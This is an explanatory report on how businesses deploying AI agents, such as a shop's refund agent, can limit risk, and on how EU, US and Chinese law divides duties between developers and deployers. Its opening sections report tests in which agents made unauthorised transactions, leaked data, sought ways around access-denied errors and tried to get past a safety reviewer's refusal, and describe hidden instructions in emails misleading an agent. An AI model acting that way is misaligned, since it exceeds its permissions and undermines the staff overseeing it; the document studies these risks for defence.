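OpenAI also tested a policy that tells the agent when to pause and ask the user for approval. The policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. But the policy did not reduce data leaks by Astra, which occurred 4.3% of the time without it and 4.5% with it. Restricting which records the agent can open would protect data more reliably, because the agent cannot leak records it has no access to.

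The shop also has to set up its restrictions properly. In another OpenAI test, agents met barriers such as access-denied errors. Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, mostly in low-stakes situations. If the shop blocked the refund page but left the agent with a staff login to the payment system, the agent might use that login just to finish its task.

### Where to put human review

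Staff cannot check everything carefully. If the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all would take 50 hours of work a day. If 8% of them are for more than $50, checking only those would take four hours. The shop could add a small random sample of the smaller refunds and refusals, so that mistakes in them do not go unnoticed for months.

A reviewer with enough time may still accept a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. In the main set of 40 scans, the researchers deliberately made 12 suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to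 19.8%. All of them could see the scans and were trained to read them. A deployed product should make far fewer mistakes, but reviewers may also look less carefully when they rarely find one.

The experiment concerned images, so its percentages don't apply to refunds or clinical notes. But it shows why a deployer should measure its reviewers' performance as well as the model's. The shop could occasionally put a false claim in the queue and see whether staff notice. It could also ask them to decide before they see the agent's recommendation, although this takes longer.

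If a hidden instruction in an email has misled the agent, its summary may describe a false claim as genuine. The approval screen should therefore show the reviewer the original email, including any hidden text, and order details taken directly from the shop's database, so that the human check does not depend on the model being checked.

A second AI model can review the agent's actions more cheaply than a person can. OpenAI's coding tool uses one to block unsafe commands. In tests, Sol tried to get past a refusal from this reviewer in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. But an email that fools the agent may also fool the reviewer, especially if the two models are similar. The shop should therefore still have people check the largest payments.

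### Logs, monitoring and complaints

For each refund, the shop should record the email, the records the agent opened, the amount, the model version and the name of anyone who approved it. Without the model version, the shop may not be able to tell whether an update caused a change in the agent's behavior. These logs contain personal details, so the shop should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

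Staff can then watch simple numbers such as total refunds per day, the share of requests the agent refuses and how often reviewers overrule it. A sudden rise in refunds of $49 would suggest that someone had discovered the $50 limit. OpenAI also monitors for misbehaviour whenever an outside customer's copy of Astra uses tools, but it can't know whether the kettle was broken. The shop can look up the order and ask for a photograph.

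Complaints reveal only some of the mistakes. A customer is likely to complain if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but probably won't if it refunds too much, so the shop also needs to check payments. It also needs someone who can overrule the agent, because a customer who appeals to the same agent will probably get the same answer. Several similar complaints may point to a fault in the product, which the shop should report to the vendor.

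Deployers need to make someone responsible for reducing risks. Among US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, ONC found that 74% held more than one group accountable for evaluating it. Two-thirds named a special committee, 60% named heads of department and 41% named IT staff. ONC compares this with banking, where it is good practice for front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors to check a model separately. Sharing accountability works best if each group has a different job.

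### Stopping, and working without the system

Barrett and colleagues advise organisations to have a way to disengage or deactivate a system that does not perform as intended, and to make specific people responsible for doing so. For the shop, the simplest way is to cancel the agent's access to the payment system. This works even if the vendor cannot be reached, and the agent can keep drafting replies. The shop should decide in advance who may do this overnight and what would justify it, such as reaching the daily limit twice in one week.

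Sometimes the developer decides when a deployer must stop using a model, as happened when Anthropic suspended Fable 5. A shop that relies on an agent for refunds would then need staff who can issue them by hand. If it cut its support team from ten people to two after the agent arrived, the people who knew the manual process may have left, and the remaining two may have forgotten it. Handling refunds manually for one day every few months would keep staff in practice and show how long the queue becomes. Paying for this spare capacity reduces the savings from automation, so the shop should include the cost when deciding whether to adopt an agent.

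### What the largest companies report

Outsiders can rarely see whether companies take these measures, but they can read what companies publish. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for passages about AI. A language model coded whether each passage acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and human reviewers checked the result for every company and risk. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, but did not influence the analysis.

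Of the 100 largest companies, 32 did not publicly acknowledge any of the risks. The researchers estimate the same of 62% of the largest 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. The 100 largest acknowledged an average of 2.9 risks each, most often discrimination (41%), weapons and cyberattacks (35%), and fraud and scams (29%).

Of the 100 largest companies, 96 were deployers, but only 15 of the 100 mentioned security weaknesses in AI systems, a category that includes attacks like the one on the refund agent. Six mentioned overreliance and unsafe use, a risk for any company that depends on staff to catch an AI system's mistakes. One mentioned the risks of several AI agents interacting.

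The study also found that 71 of the top 100 companies described at least one measure to reduce AI risks. Since only 68 acknowledged a risk, at least three described measures without naming any of the 24 risks. Companies rarely explained which risk each measure was meant to address, so readers could not judge whether it was suitable. For example, a bank might say it has "human oversight" without saying whether a person approves each payment or reads a report once a year.

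A company may manage a risk well without discussing it publicly, or publish good principles and ignore them. The researchers emailed 173 companies to ask for corrections or missing documents, and 16 responded. The results are better evidence of what investors and regulators can find out than of how safely companies use AI. Assessing safety would require inspecting the companies' systems or asking their staff.

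### A bank and a small firm

Large firms use AI more than small ones. *Unmitigated?* cites US census figures showing that 42% of companies with at least 250 employees used it by August 2026, compared with 22% of all businesses. Large firms also have more people to check it. If a large bank and a small shop both want a refund agent, they will find some measures about equally easy, but the shop will be unable to take others.

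| Measure | What it requires | Bank | Small shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the agent or limiting it to drafts | Authority over the work | A committee decides | The owner decides |
| Limits and approvals for payments | Authority, and software that allows them | Can build them into its own systems | Depends on the settings in the products it buys |
| Handling complaints and working by hand | Authority and staff time | Has a large support team | The owner may do both |
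| Testing on past cases | Records and some skill in testing | Has specialists and years of data | Can try a few hundred old emails |
| Testing with hidden instructions | Security expertise | Can employ or hire attackers | Relies mainly on the vendor |
| Examining the weights or training data | Access from the developer | Rarely has it for a closed model | Does not have it |

Deployers can put several of the most effective protections in place using their authority over the business, without technical expertise. For example, a shop whose software has no daily limit could pay refunds from a separate account and put $2,000 in it each morning. The agent could not spend more than the account held, even if a thief tricked it, and the owner would not need to understand prompt injection. The owner can also stop the agent within minutes, whereas a bank may first have to find out which departments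 use its agent and which other systems depend on it.

Expertise matters more for problems that build up slowly. An agent that wrongly refuses 2% more customers with poor English may never reach a spending limit or cause an obvious rise in complaints. A bank's analysts could find the pattern by comparing thousands of decisions. A small shop may have too few cases to tell the pattern from chance, even if its owner knows what to look for.

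Banks may not use their resources well. The 21 finance and insurance companies in the top 100 acknowledged 2.9 risks on average, the same as the whole group and far fewer than the 7.1 among information companies, which include software and telecoms firms. Across all sectors, when experts judged a company's sector extremely vulnerable to a risk, the company failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

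Small firms could share the work that none of them can do alone. If 5,000 shops use the same refund agent, the vendor or a trade association could test it once against hidden instructions and give all of them the results. Each shop would still have to test its own refund rules and decide how much money the agent may handle, since a $50 limit that suits a shop selling kettles would be too low for one selling sofas.

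## What developers and deployers need to tell each other

A shop can test an AI refund agent on its own emails, but it can't see how the developer trained the model or which faults the developer has already found. The developer knows this, but doesn't know who writes to the shop or which refunds went wrong last week. More testing before release would not fully solve this. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks of advanced models depend heavily on context and may only become apparent once people use them.

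| Information | Who has it | Who needs it | What often stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation, including how the developer trained the model | Developer | Companies that build on the model | Trade secrecy |
| Results of safety tests | Developer and outside evaluators | Companies choosing a model | Fear of lawsuits, or details that could help attackers |
| Limits of use | Developer and vendor | Deployers and users | Nobody has tested that use |
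| Notice of model changes | Developer | Vendors and deployers | Cost, or a belief that the change is harmless |
| Incidents | Users and deployers | Vendor, developer and other deployers | Fear of liability, and lack of staff time |
| Misuse | Deployers know the user, while developers see patterns across customers | Both | Privacy and security |
| Unexpected behaviour that harmed nobody | Users and deployers | Vendor and developer | Nobody thinks it worth reporting |

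### Why users do not hear about risks

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why a company that uses AI may not know about risks created earlier in the supply chain. The simplest is that the developer or vendor knows about a risk, such as a model's tendency to confuse rare drug names, but does not disclose it, most likely to protect its business.

Sometimes the company that created the risk doesn't know about it either. For example, a scribe vendor may weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, and the vendor can't warn hospitals if it hasn't noticed the change.

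Other risks arise only when products from different companies are used together. A speech recogniser may misspell an unusual drug name, and a language model may then "correct" it to a common drug that sounds similar. Each company could test its own product thoroughly and still miss this error.

A duty to disclose helps mainly when a company is withholding something it knows. It helps less with unknown risks, because somebody has to find them first. For example, only a test of the finished product would reveal the drug-name fault. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly concludes that disclosure duties do not adequately address responsibility split among many companies. It also argues that agents widen the existing knowledge gaps between model developers, system builders and deployers.

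### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers tell the public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave each of 13 developers one point for every item it adequately disclosed, out of 100. The items cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Seven developers prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Developers could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

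The final average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Google scored 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The average fell partly because the researchers added 55 new items, made others stricter, and scored a different set of companies. But some developers also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing.

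For a company that builds on these models, some items matter much more than others.

| Item | Developers that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Tests of what the model can do | 12 |
| A list of the risks the developer considered | 9 |
| Rules for numbering versions and retiring old ones | At most 7 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well safeguards work | 3 |
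| How far the training data overlaps with the tests | 0 |

The last item affects how much a buyer can trust the others. If a model trained on the questions in a medical test, it may score well only because it remembers the answers.

Developers gave several reasons for withholding information. Google said that details of computing and model design could reveal trade secrets, and that details of training data could help people who want to corrupt the data. Anthropic called information proprietary for 27 of the 100 items. These concerns may be genuine, but IBM disclosed every item about the resources behind its model, so secrecy is partly a choice. Wan and colleagues also suggest that publishing the results of risk tests could expose a developer to lawsuits, whereas publishing results about a model's abilities helps to sell it.

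The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues think this is because business customers take on some of a model's risk and want assurances about it. A bank may be able to insist on those assurances, but a small shop probably can't.

The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a developer could score well by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model. Every item counts equally, so a developer gains as much from publishing its water use as its risk tests. The seven developers that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because the reports let them release new information. The index also leaves out anything a developer tells customers privately.

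A developer can even earn a point by saying what information it lacks and who has it. Writer received full marks for usage data and IBM received 80%, although both said they lacked key information from deployers about how much people used their models and for what. So even the most open developers know little about how their models are used after a sale.

### What EU law requires developers to share

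The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give information about the model to "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on it. The Act's minimum list, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII*, includes the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system that can use it, the acceptable-use policy, and how the model works with other hardware and software.

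Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Under its documentation section, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories promise to keep this information up to date. They also promise to answer, normally within 14 days, a downstream provider's requests for anything else it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits. For example, a scribe vendor could ask how often the model confuses drug names.

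The developer may still withhold trade secrets. The exemption for most free and open-source models also covers these commitments. When Wan and colleagues published the index, seven of the 13 developers it covered had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. The other five, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had signed none of it and must show compliance in another way.

A hospital that uses an AI scribe as supplied is not a downstream provider, so it depends on the vendor to ask the right questions and pass on the answers. This is a weakness because the hospital may be the first to realise that a question needs asking.

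Since August 2026, downstream providers have been able to complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, if a developer breaks these rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks providers to explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and, where possible, attach evidence. The Commission handles complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones. The AI Office can also request documents directly from developers.

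A vendor can easily show that a developer ignored its request, but showing that the developer hid a fault is much harder, since the vendor may not know the fault exists. A small vendor may also hesitate to complain about a supplier it cannot easily replace. Vendors can use the channel only to report breaches of the Act, not every wrong drug name.

### When a model changes without notice

Deployers' test results apply only to the model version they tested. Developers that sign the EU code promise to update their documentation when they release a new version, but the code's documentation chapter does not require them to warn customers in advance. Amazon said in 2024 that it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch, because performance might change. In 2025 it disclosed no such policy for its newer Nova models, although its Bedrock service labels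 each model's lifecycle stage.

In an invented example, a scribe vendor tests a model on 3,000 consultations and finds a wrong drug name in six notes, or 0.2%. It then sells the scribe to 40 hospitals that each produce 500 notes a month. In March, the model's developer updates it without telling anyone. The new version corrects misspelled words better and scores higher on the developer's own tests, which use typed text. But the vendor's speech recogniser often misspells the names of unusual drugs, and the model now replaces more of them with the names of common drugs, which raises the error rate to 1%.

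| Each month | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug names at each hospital | 1 | 5 |
| Reports from each hospital, if doctors report one error in ten | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Reports to the vendor from all 40 hospitals | 4 | 20 |

A typical hospital goes from one report every ten months to one every two months, which its staff could easily attribute to chance. The vendor can see that something is wrong because it receives reports from all the hospitals, but it has not changed its product, so it may look for the cause in the wrong place. The hospitals still rely on a test that found an error rate of 0.2%.

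If the developer had given 30 days' notice and kept the old version running, the vendor could have repeated its test before switching. It would have expected about 30 errors instead of six. To save time, it could have used software to compare the drug names in the old and new notes, and asked staff to read only the notes where they differed. The vendor would also have known where to look if the developer had described the change as "better at correcting misspelled words" rather than "general improvements".

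Giving notice costs the developer money, because it has to run two versions at once. It can also be dangerous if the update repairs a security flaw, since attackers would learn of the flaw before it was fixed. In that case, the developer should make the repair first and tell customers immediately afterwards. Vendors can partly protect themselves by running the same few hundred transcripts through the model every night. A sudden change in the notes would suggest that the developer had updated the model, but it wouldn't show what had changed.

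### Getting reports back to the developer

People usually report a fault to the company they deal with directly. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with products, 81% had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a public authority. Wei and Heim cite the poll in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) and expect AI users to behave similarly. Reports about an AI scribe will therefore tend to stop at the hospital or the vendor unless someone passes them on.

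Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They set out seven choices for anyone designing a reporting system for AI.

| Choice | Options | A consideration for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from mistakes, or holding companies accountable | The threat of fines can deter voluntary reports |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, other outsiders or governments | Different parties know different parts of the story |
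| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Sharing a security weakness may help attackers |
| How far the risk has gone | A flaw, exposure to the flaw, a near miss or actual harm | Near misses are much more common than harm |
| Whether to require reports | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory systems need clear definitions |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Anonymity reduces fear but makes follow-up harder |
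| What happens next | Sharing information, publishing it, an audit or regulatory action | Researchers have not agreed on how to investigate AI incidents |

A reporting system's purpose affects most other choices about its design. US aviation has a voluntary system meant for learning, run by the space agency NASA because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the US railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would co-operate as airlines have, because the developers compete fiercely and already share little about their models. They suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and for accountability.

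A system for learning from incidents should include near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A wrong drug name that a doctor corrects before signing the note is also a near miss. Reporting it has to be quick, or the doctor will fix the note without reporting the error.

Mandatory reporting is better suited to serious harm, and the law can set deadlines for it. Wei and Heim cite research showing that when US states required companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. An AI law that covered only "malfunctions" could have a similar loophole, because a developer might argue that a model correcting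 a misspelled word was working as intended.

Fear of liability discourages reporting at every level. In one survey of healthcare staff, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a court case. Companies may also keep fewer records if they expect to have to hand them over. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) advises companies that want to collect incident reports to start by bringing their legal and engineering work together. Otherwise the lawyers may discourage staff from writing down the details that engineers need.

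Often no single party can write a complete incident report. A template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has fields for the model's name and version, its intended and actual use, its level of autonomy, its connections to other tools and its known limitations. A hospital can describe how the doctor used the scribe and what happened to the patient, but may not know which model was running. The vendor could add the model and version automatically if the developer labels its versions, but it might enter the wrong version if the developer updates the model without notice.

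AI agents make incidents harder to notice. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that a deployer could be unable to see the later effects of an agent's actions, even if it monitors the agent. For instance, if a shop's agent sends a supplier the wrong order, the supplier may discover the mistake first. The paper suggests giving both agents and outsiders a way to report incidents, and filtering out false or useless reports.

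*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that incident reporting is relatively cheap because companies bear a reporting cost only when something goes wrong, and governments can ask for less paperwork about minor incidents. This argument covers the cost of filing reports but not the cost of the constant monitoring needed to notice incidents, most of which falls on deployers. Deployers have more reason to pay for monitoring if they get something in return. In the scribe example, the developer could use one vendor's report to warn every other customer that combines its model with speech recognition, without naming the vendor or its hospitals.

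## How the law divides duties between developers and deployers

Vendors and deployers often need information that a developer has little commercial reason to give them. The law can require the developer to share it, and can specify who must test a system, supervise it and report its failures. The EU's AI Act spreads these duties along the supply chain, while the main US state laws on advanced models apply almost entirely to developers.

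The Act has one set of rules for foundation models and another for the AI systems that companies build on them. Under both, the "provider" is the company that develops the model or system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. An employee who operates a system for a deployer is not a separate deployer.

### A hiring tool under the EU AI Act

Suppose a software vendor pays to use another company's language model and builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. A retailer buys the tool to help choose shop staff. The dates below take account of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus.

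| Company | Legal role | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Document the model and summarise its training content | Since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Model developer, if the model is a systemic-risk model | The same, with extra duties (Article 55) | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
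| Vendor | Provider of a high-risk system (Article 16) | Show that the tool meets the Act's requirements, and correct it if it does not | From 2 December 2027 |
| Retailer | Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, supervise the tool, inform applicants | From 2 December 2027 |

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every model developer to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. The exemption for free and open-source models covers only the first two duties. The four duties help the vendor understand the model, but they don't require the developer to make it fair to job applicants.

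Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the developer of a systemic-risk model must also test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model against cyberattacks. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice adds detail. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that developers that follow the code must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and restrict or hold back a model if the risk is unacceptable. Biased hiring is not one of the four risks they must always assess, so most of the work of preventing it will probably fall to the vendor and the retailer.

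The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system, so the vendor has the heaviest duties for this use. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended law, shows what the vendor will need: a quality management system, technical records, an entry in an EU database, and a formal assessment of the tool before it goes on sale. The vendor will do this assessment itself, because only biometric systems, among the sensitive uses the Act lists, may need an outside assessor.

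The vendor cannot do this well without the model's developer, so the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A vendor that downloads an open-weight model would therefore seem to need an agreement with its developer, even if the two have never been in contact. It is unclear whether a standard licence would be enough.

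The retailer's duties mostly concern things it controls. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must follow the vendor's instructions and put trained people with enough authority in charge of oversight. It must also keep any of the tool's logs that it controls for at least six months, so a small retailer whose vendor stores all the logs is not in breach for not keeping them. Similarly, it is responsible for the quality of the data it puts in only as far as it controls that data. It must tell its workers and their representatives before it uses the tool on them, and tell applicants that they are subject to it. If the retailer has reason to think the tool is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor and the authorities.

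A city council that used the same tool would also have to assess, before using it, how it might affect people's fundamental rights, including who could be harmed and how they could complain. A private company that provides public services would have to do the same, but an ordinary retailer would not. A rejected applicant may be harmed just as much whichever organisation uses the tool, so the difference reflects the special duties of public bodies more than the size of the risk.

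### When a deployer becomes a provider

The retailer could take on the vendor's duties without writing any software. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which this happens. The retailer could put its own brand on the tool, or substantially modify it, perhaps by retraining it on past hiring decisions. It could also take a system that is not high-risk and give it a high-risk purpose, for example by asking a general chatbot to rank applicants. (A separate rule, based on computing power, covers companies that modify the model itself.)

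The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. The Omnibus specifies that the original provider must supply documentation, warn of known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. It also makes refusal punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

However, the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Any chatbot company could add this to its terms, but according to *Regulating AI Agents*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excluded high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not help a provider whose other material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

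The outcome for the retailer would therefore depend on what the chatbot company had written. If the company advertised its chatbot to recruiters, it would probably be the provider of a high-risk system. If it had consistently ruled out hiring, the retailer would become the provider, with no right to the documents it needed to assess the system. If the aim is for the retailer to make the chatbot safe, this gives the duty to a company poorly equipped to carry it out. Article 25 works better as a deterrent, since a retailer that knows the rule will buy a tool made for hiring, but a shop manager who pastes 40 CVs into a chatbot probably doesn't know it.

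Companies also lack official advice on these boundaries. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a report by the think tank CERRE, noted that the AI Office was still developing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The vendor's and the retailer's duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they did this mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready in time. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

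The dates for model developers' duties did not change. For 16 months, the Act therefore places much stricter duties on the company that trained the model than on the vendor that turned it into a hiring tool or the retailer that uses it to reject applicants. This order suits dangers that come from the model itself, such as help with weapons, but not biased hiring, which depends on how the vendor designs the ranking and what the retailer does with it. Data protection and discrimination laws still apply, but an applicant who doesn't know about the tool is unlikely to use them.

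If a vendor first sells a tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once the tool's design changes significantly. The vendor can keep selling the old design to new customers after that date. But providers and deployers of tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change.

The vendor therefore has a reason to launch early and change little, even if a redesign would make the tool fairer. But it may not be able to keep the tool unchanged. If the developer replaces the model behind its API, somebody will have to decide whether the hiring tool's design has changed significantly.

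The Omnibus also lets deployers and model developers check for bias using data that EU law treats as especially sensitive, though nothing obliges them to check. The retailer, for example, needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a tool rejects more applicants from one ethnic group. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose. Deployers and model developers may use it only when it is strictly necessary and other data would not work, and they must delete it afterwards.

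This will be less useful because one of the conditions bars a company from passing the sensitive data on to anyone else, so the vendor cannot simply collect it from all its customers. Suppose a tool shortlists 30% of applicants from one group and 24% from another. A retailer with 100 applicants from each group could easily see a gap of that size by chance. With 1,000 from each, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but few retailers have that many applicants. The vendor has enough customers to detect the problem but cannot pool their data. The drug-name errors were similarly too rare for any one hospital to notice.

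### Duties that already bind deployers

Deployers do have some duties now. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains three that took effect on 2 August 2026:

- They must tell people when they use a system to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits.
- They must label deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made images, audio or video that people could take for genuine.
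- They must label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed it or exercised editorial control. Checking the spelling does not count as a review.

Providers must also design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. A deployer cannot rely on these marks to label a deepfake, because viewers need a label they can see or hear without special software.

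Few of these rules help the retailer's applicants. If the tool interviews them through a chatbot, the vendor must make sure they know they are talking to a machine. If it only ranks their CVs, Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell them that AI is being used, and the retailer's own duty to tell them starts in December 2027.

Deployers and providers must also support their staff's understanding of AI. Until July 2026, the Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Under the Omnibus, they now need only take measures to develop it and need not guarantee any particular level. A retailer might satisfy the new rule with a short course, even if the managers who took it could not recognise a bad ranking.

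The Omnibus divided responsibility more carefully in its ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or sexual abuse material involving children. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it by failing to take reasonable preventive measures when users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical changes to the system. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. It is not responsible for making it by accident, or for using a badly protected system for lawful work.

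This division fits what each party can do. The provider can filter training data, train the model to refuse and screen its outputs, while the deployer knows what it is trying to make. The exception for significant technical changes also fits, because the developer of an open-weight model can't prevent everything that others do to it. But someone who retrains a model to make these images and then offers it to others becomes responsible as a provider.

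### Large developers under US state law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. Fines reach $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers.

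New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

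The revenue threshold spares start-ups, but it would also spare a small company with a very capable model. For a developer just above the threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, while fines under the EU's transparency rules can reach 3%. The threat of bad publicity may matter more to these companies than the fine.

These laws do not cover the vendor or the retailer in the hiring example, and biased hiring is not the kind of catastrophe they address. They also don't require businesses that use a model to tell its developer about incidents, and a developer can report only the incidents it learns about. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, by contrast, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the authorities.

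A 2024 Colorado law would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that influence important decisions, including hiring. The state postponed it, and in 2026 adopted the law that divides liability by relative fault. A rejected applicant in Denver might therefore have a claim against both the vendor and the retailer, and a court would have to decide how much each was at fault.

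The federal government has tried to stop states from making such rules. A budget bill would have imposed a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to keep complying unless Congress or a court intervenes. By November 2026 New York had opened registration for the developers covered by its law, according to the news site The Paypers.

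### China's rules for public services

China gives most of the duties to whoever offers an AI service to the public, whether or not that company trained the model. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Article 9 makes the provider responsible, as the producer, for the content its service generates. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. Organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt, so a retailer that used a model internally to rank CVs would have no duties under these measures.

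When one company is responsible, users and officials know whom to approach. But a company that rents a model through an API may be unable to retrain it, so it may have to rely on the developer to fix a fault. The EU's approach involves more companies and more paperwork, but it gives the company renting the model a legal right to some help from the developer.

### Where agents strain the categories

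AI agents make the roles in the EU's AI Act harder to apply. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. An agent can violate all three assumptions during ordinary office work.

Suppose the retailer gives a general office agent access to its email. A manager asks the agent to clear the inbox, and it archives several job applications that look weak. The agent has helped decide who gets a job, although nobody sold it as a hiring tool or chose to use it as one. The Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, which is a poor guide to what an agent will do while completing a task.

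The Commission's draft guidelines partly address this problem. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reports that they extend the high-risk category to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A vendor could not avoid the rules by having one agent read the CVs, a second score them and a third write the rejections. But the guidelines may still miss the inbox agent, because nobody would have written down a hiring purpose for it.

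Its provider would also struggle to show that the system performs well. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this requirement is a poor fit for tasks without a single correct answer. It gives the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Hiring is similar. A vendor can measure how often its tool misreads a date on a CV, but two good managers may disagree about who should get the job.

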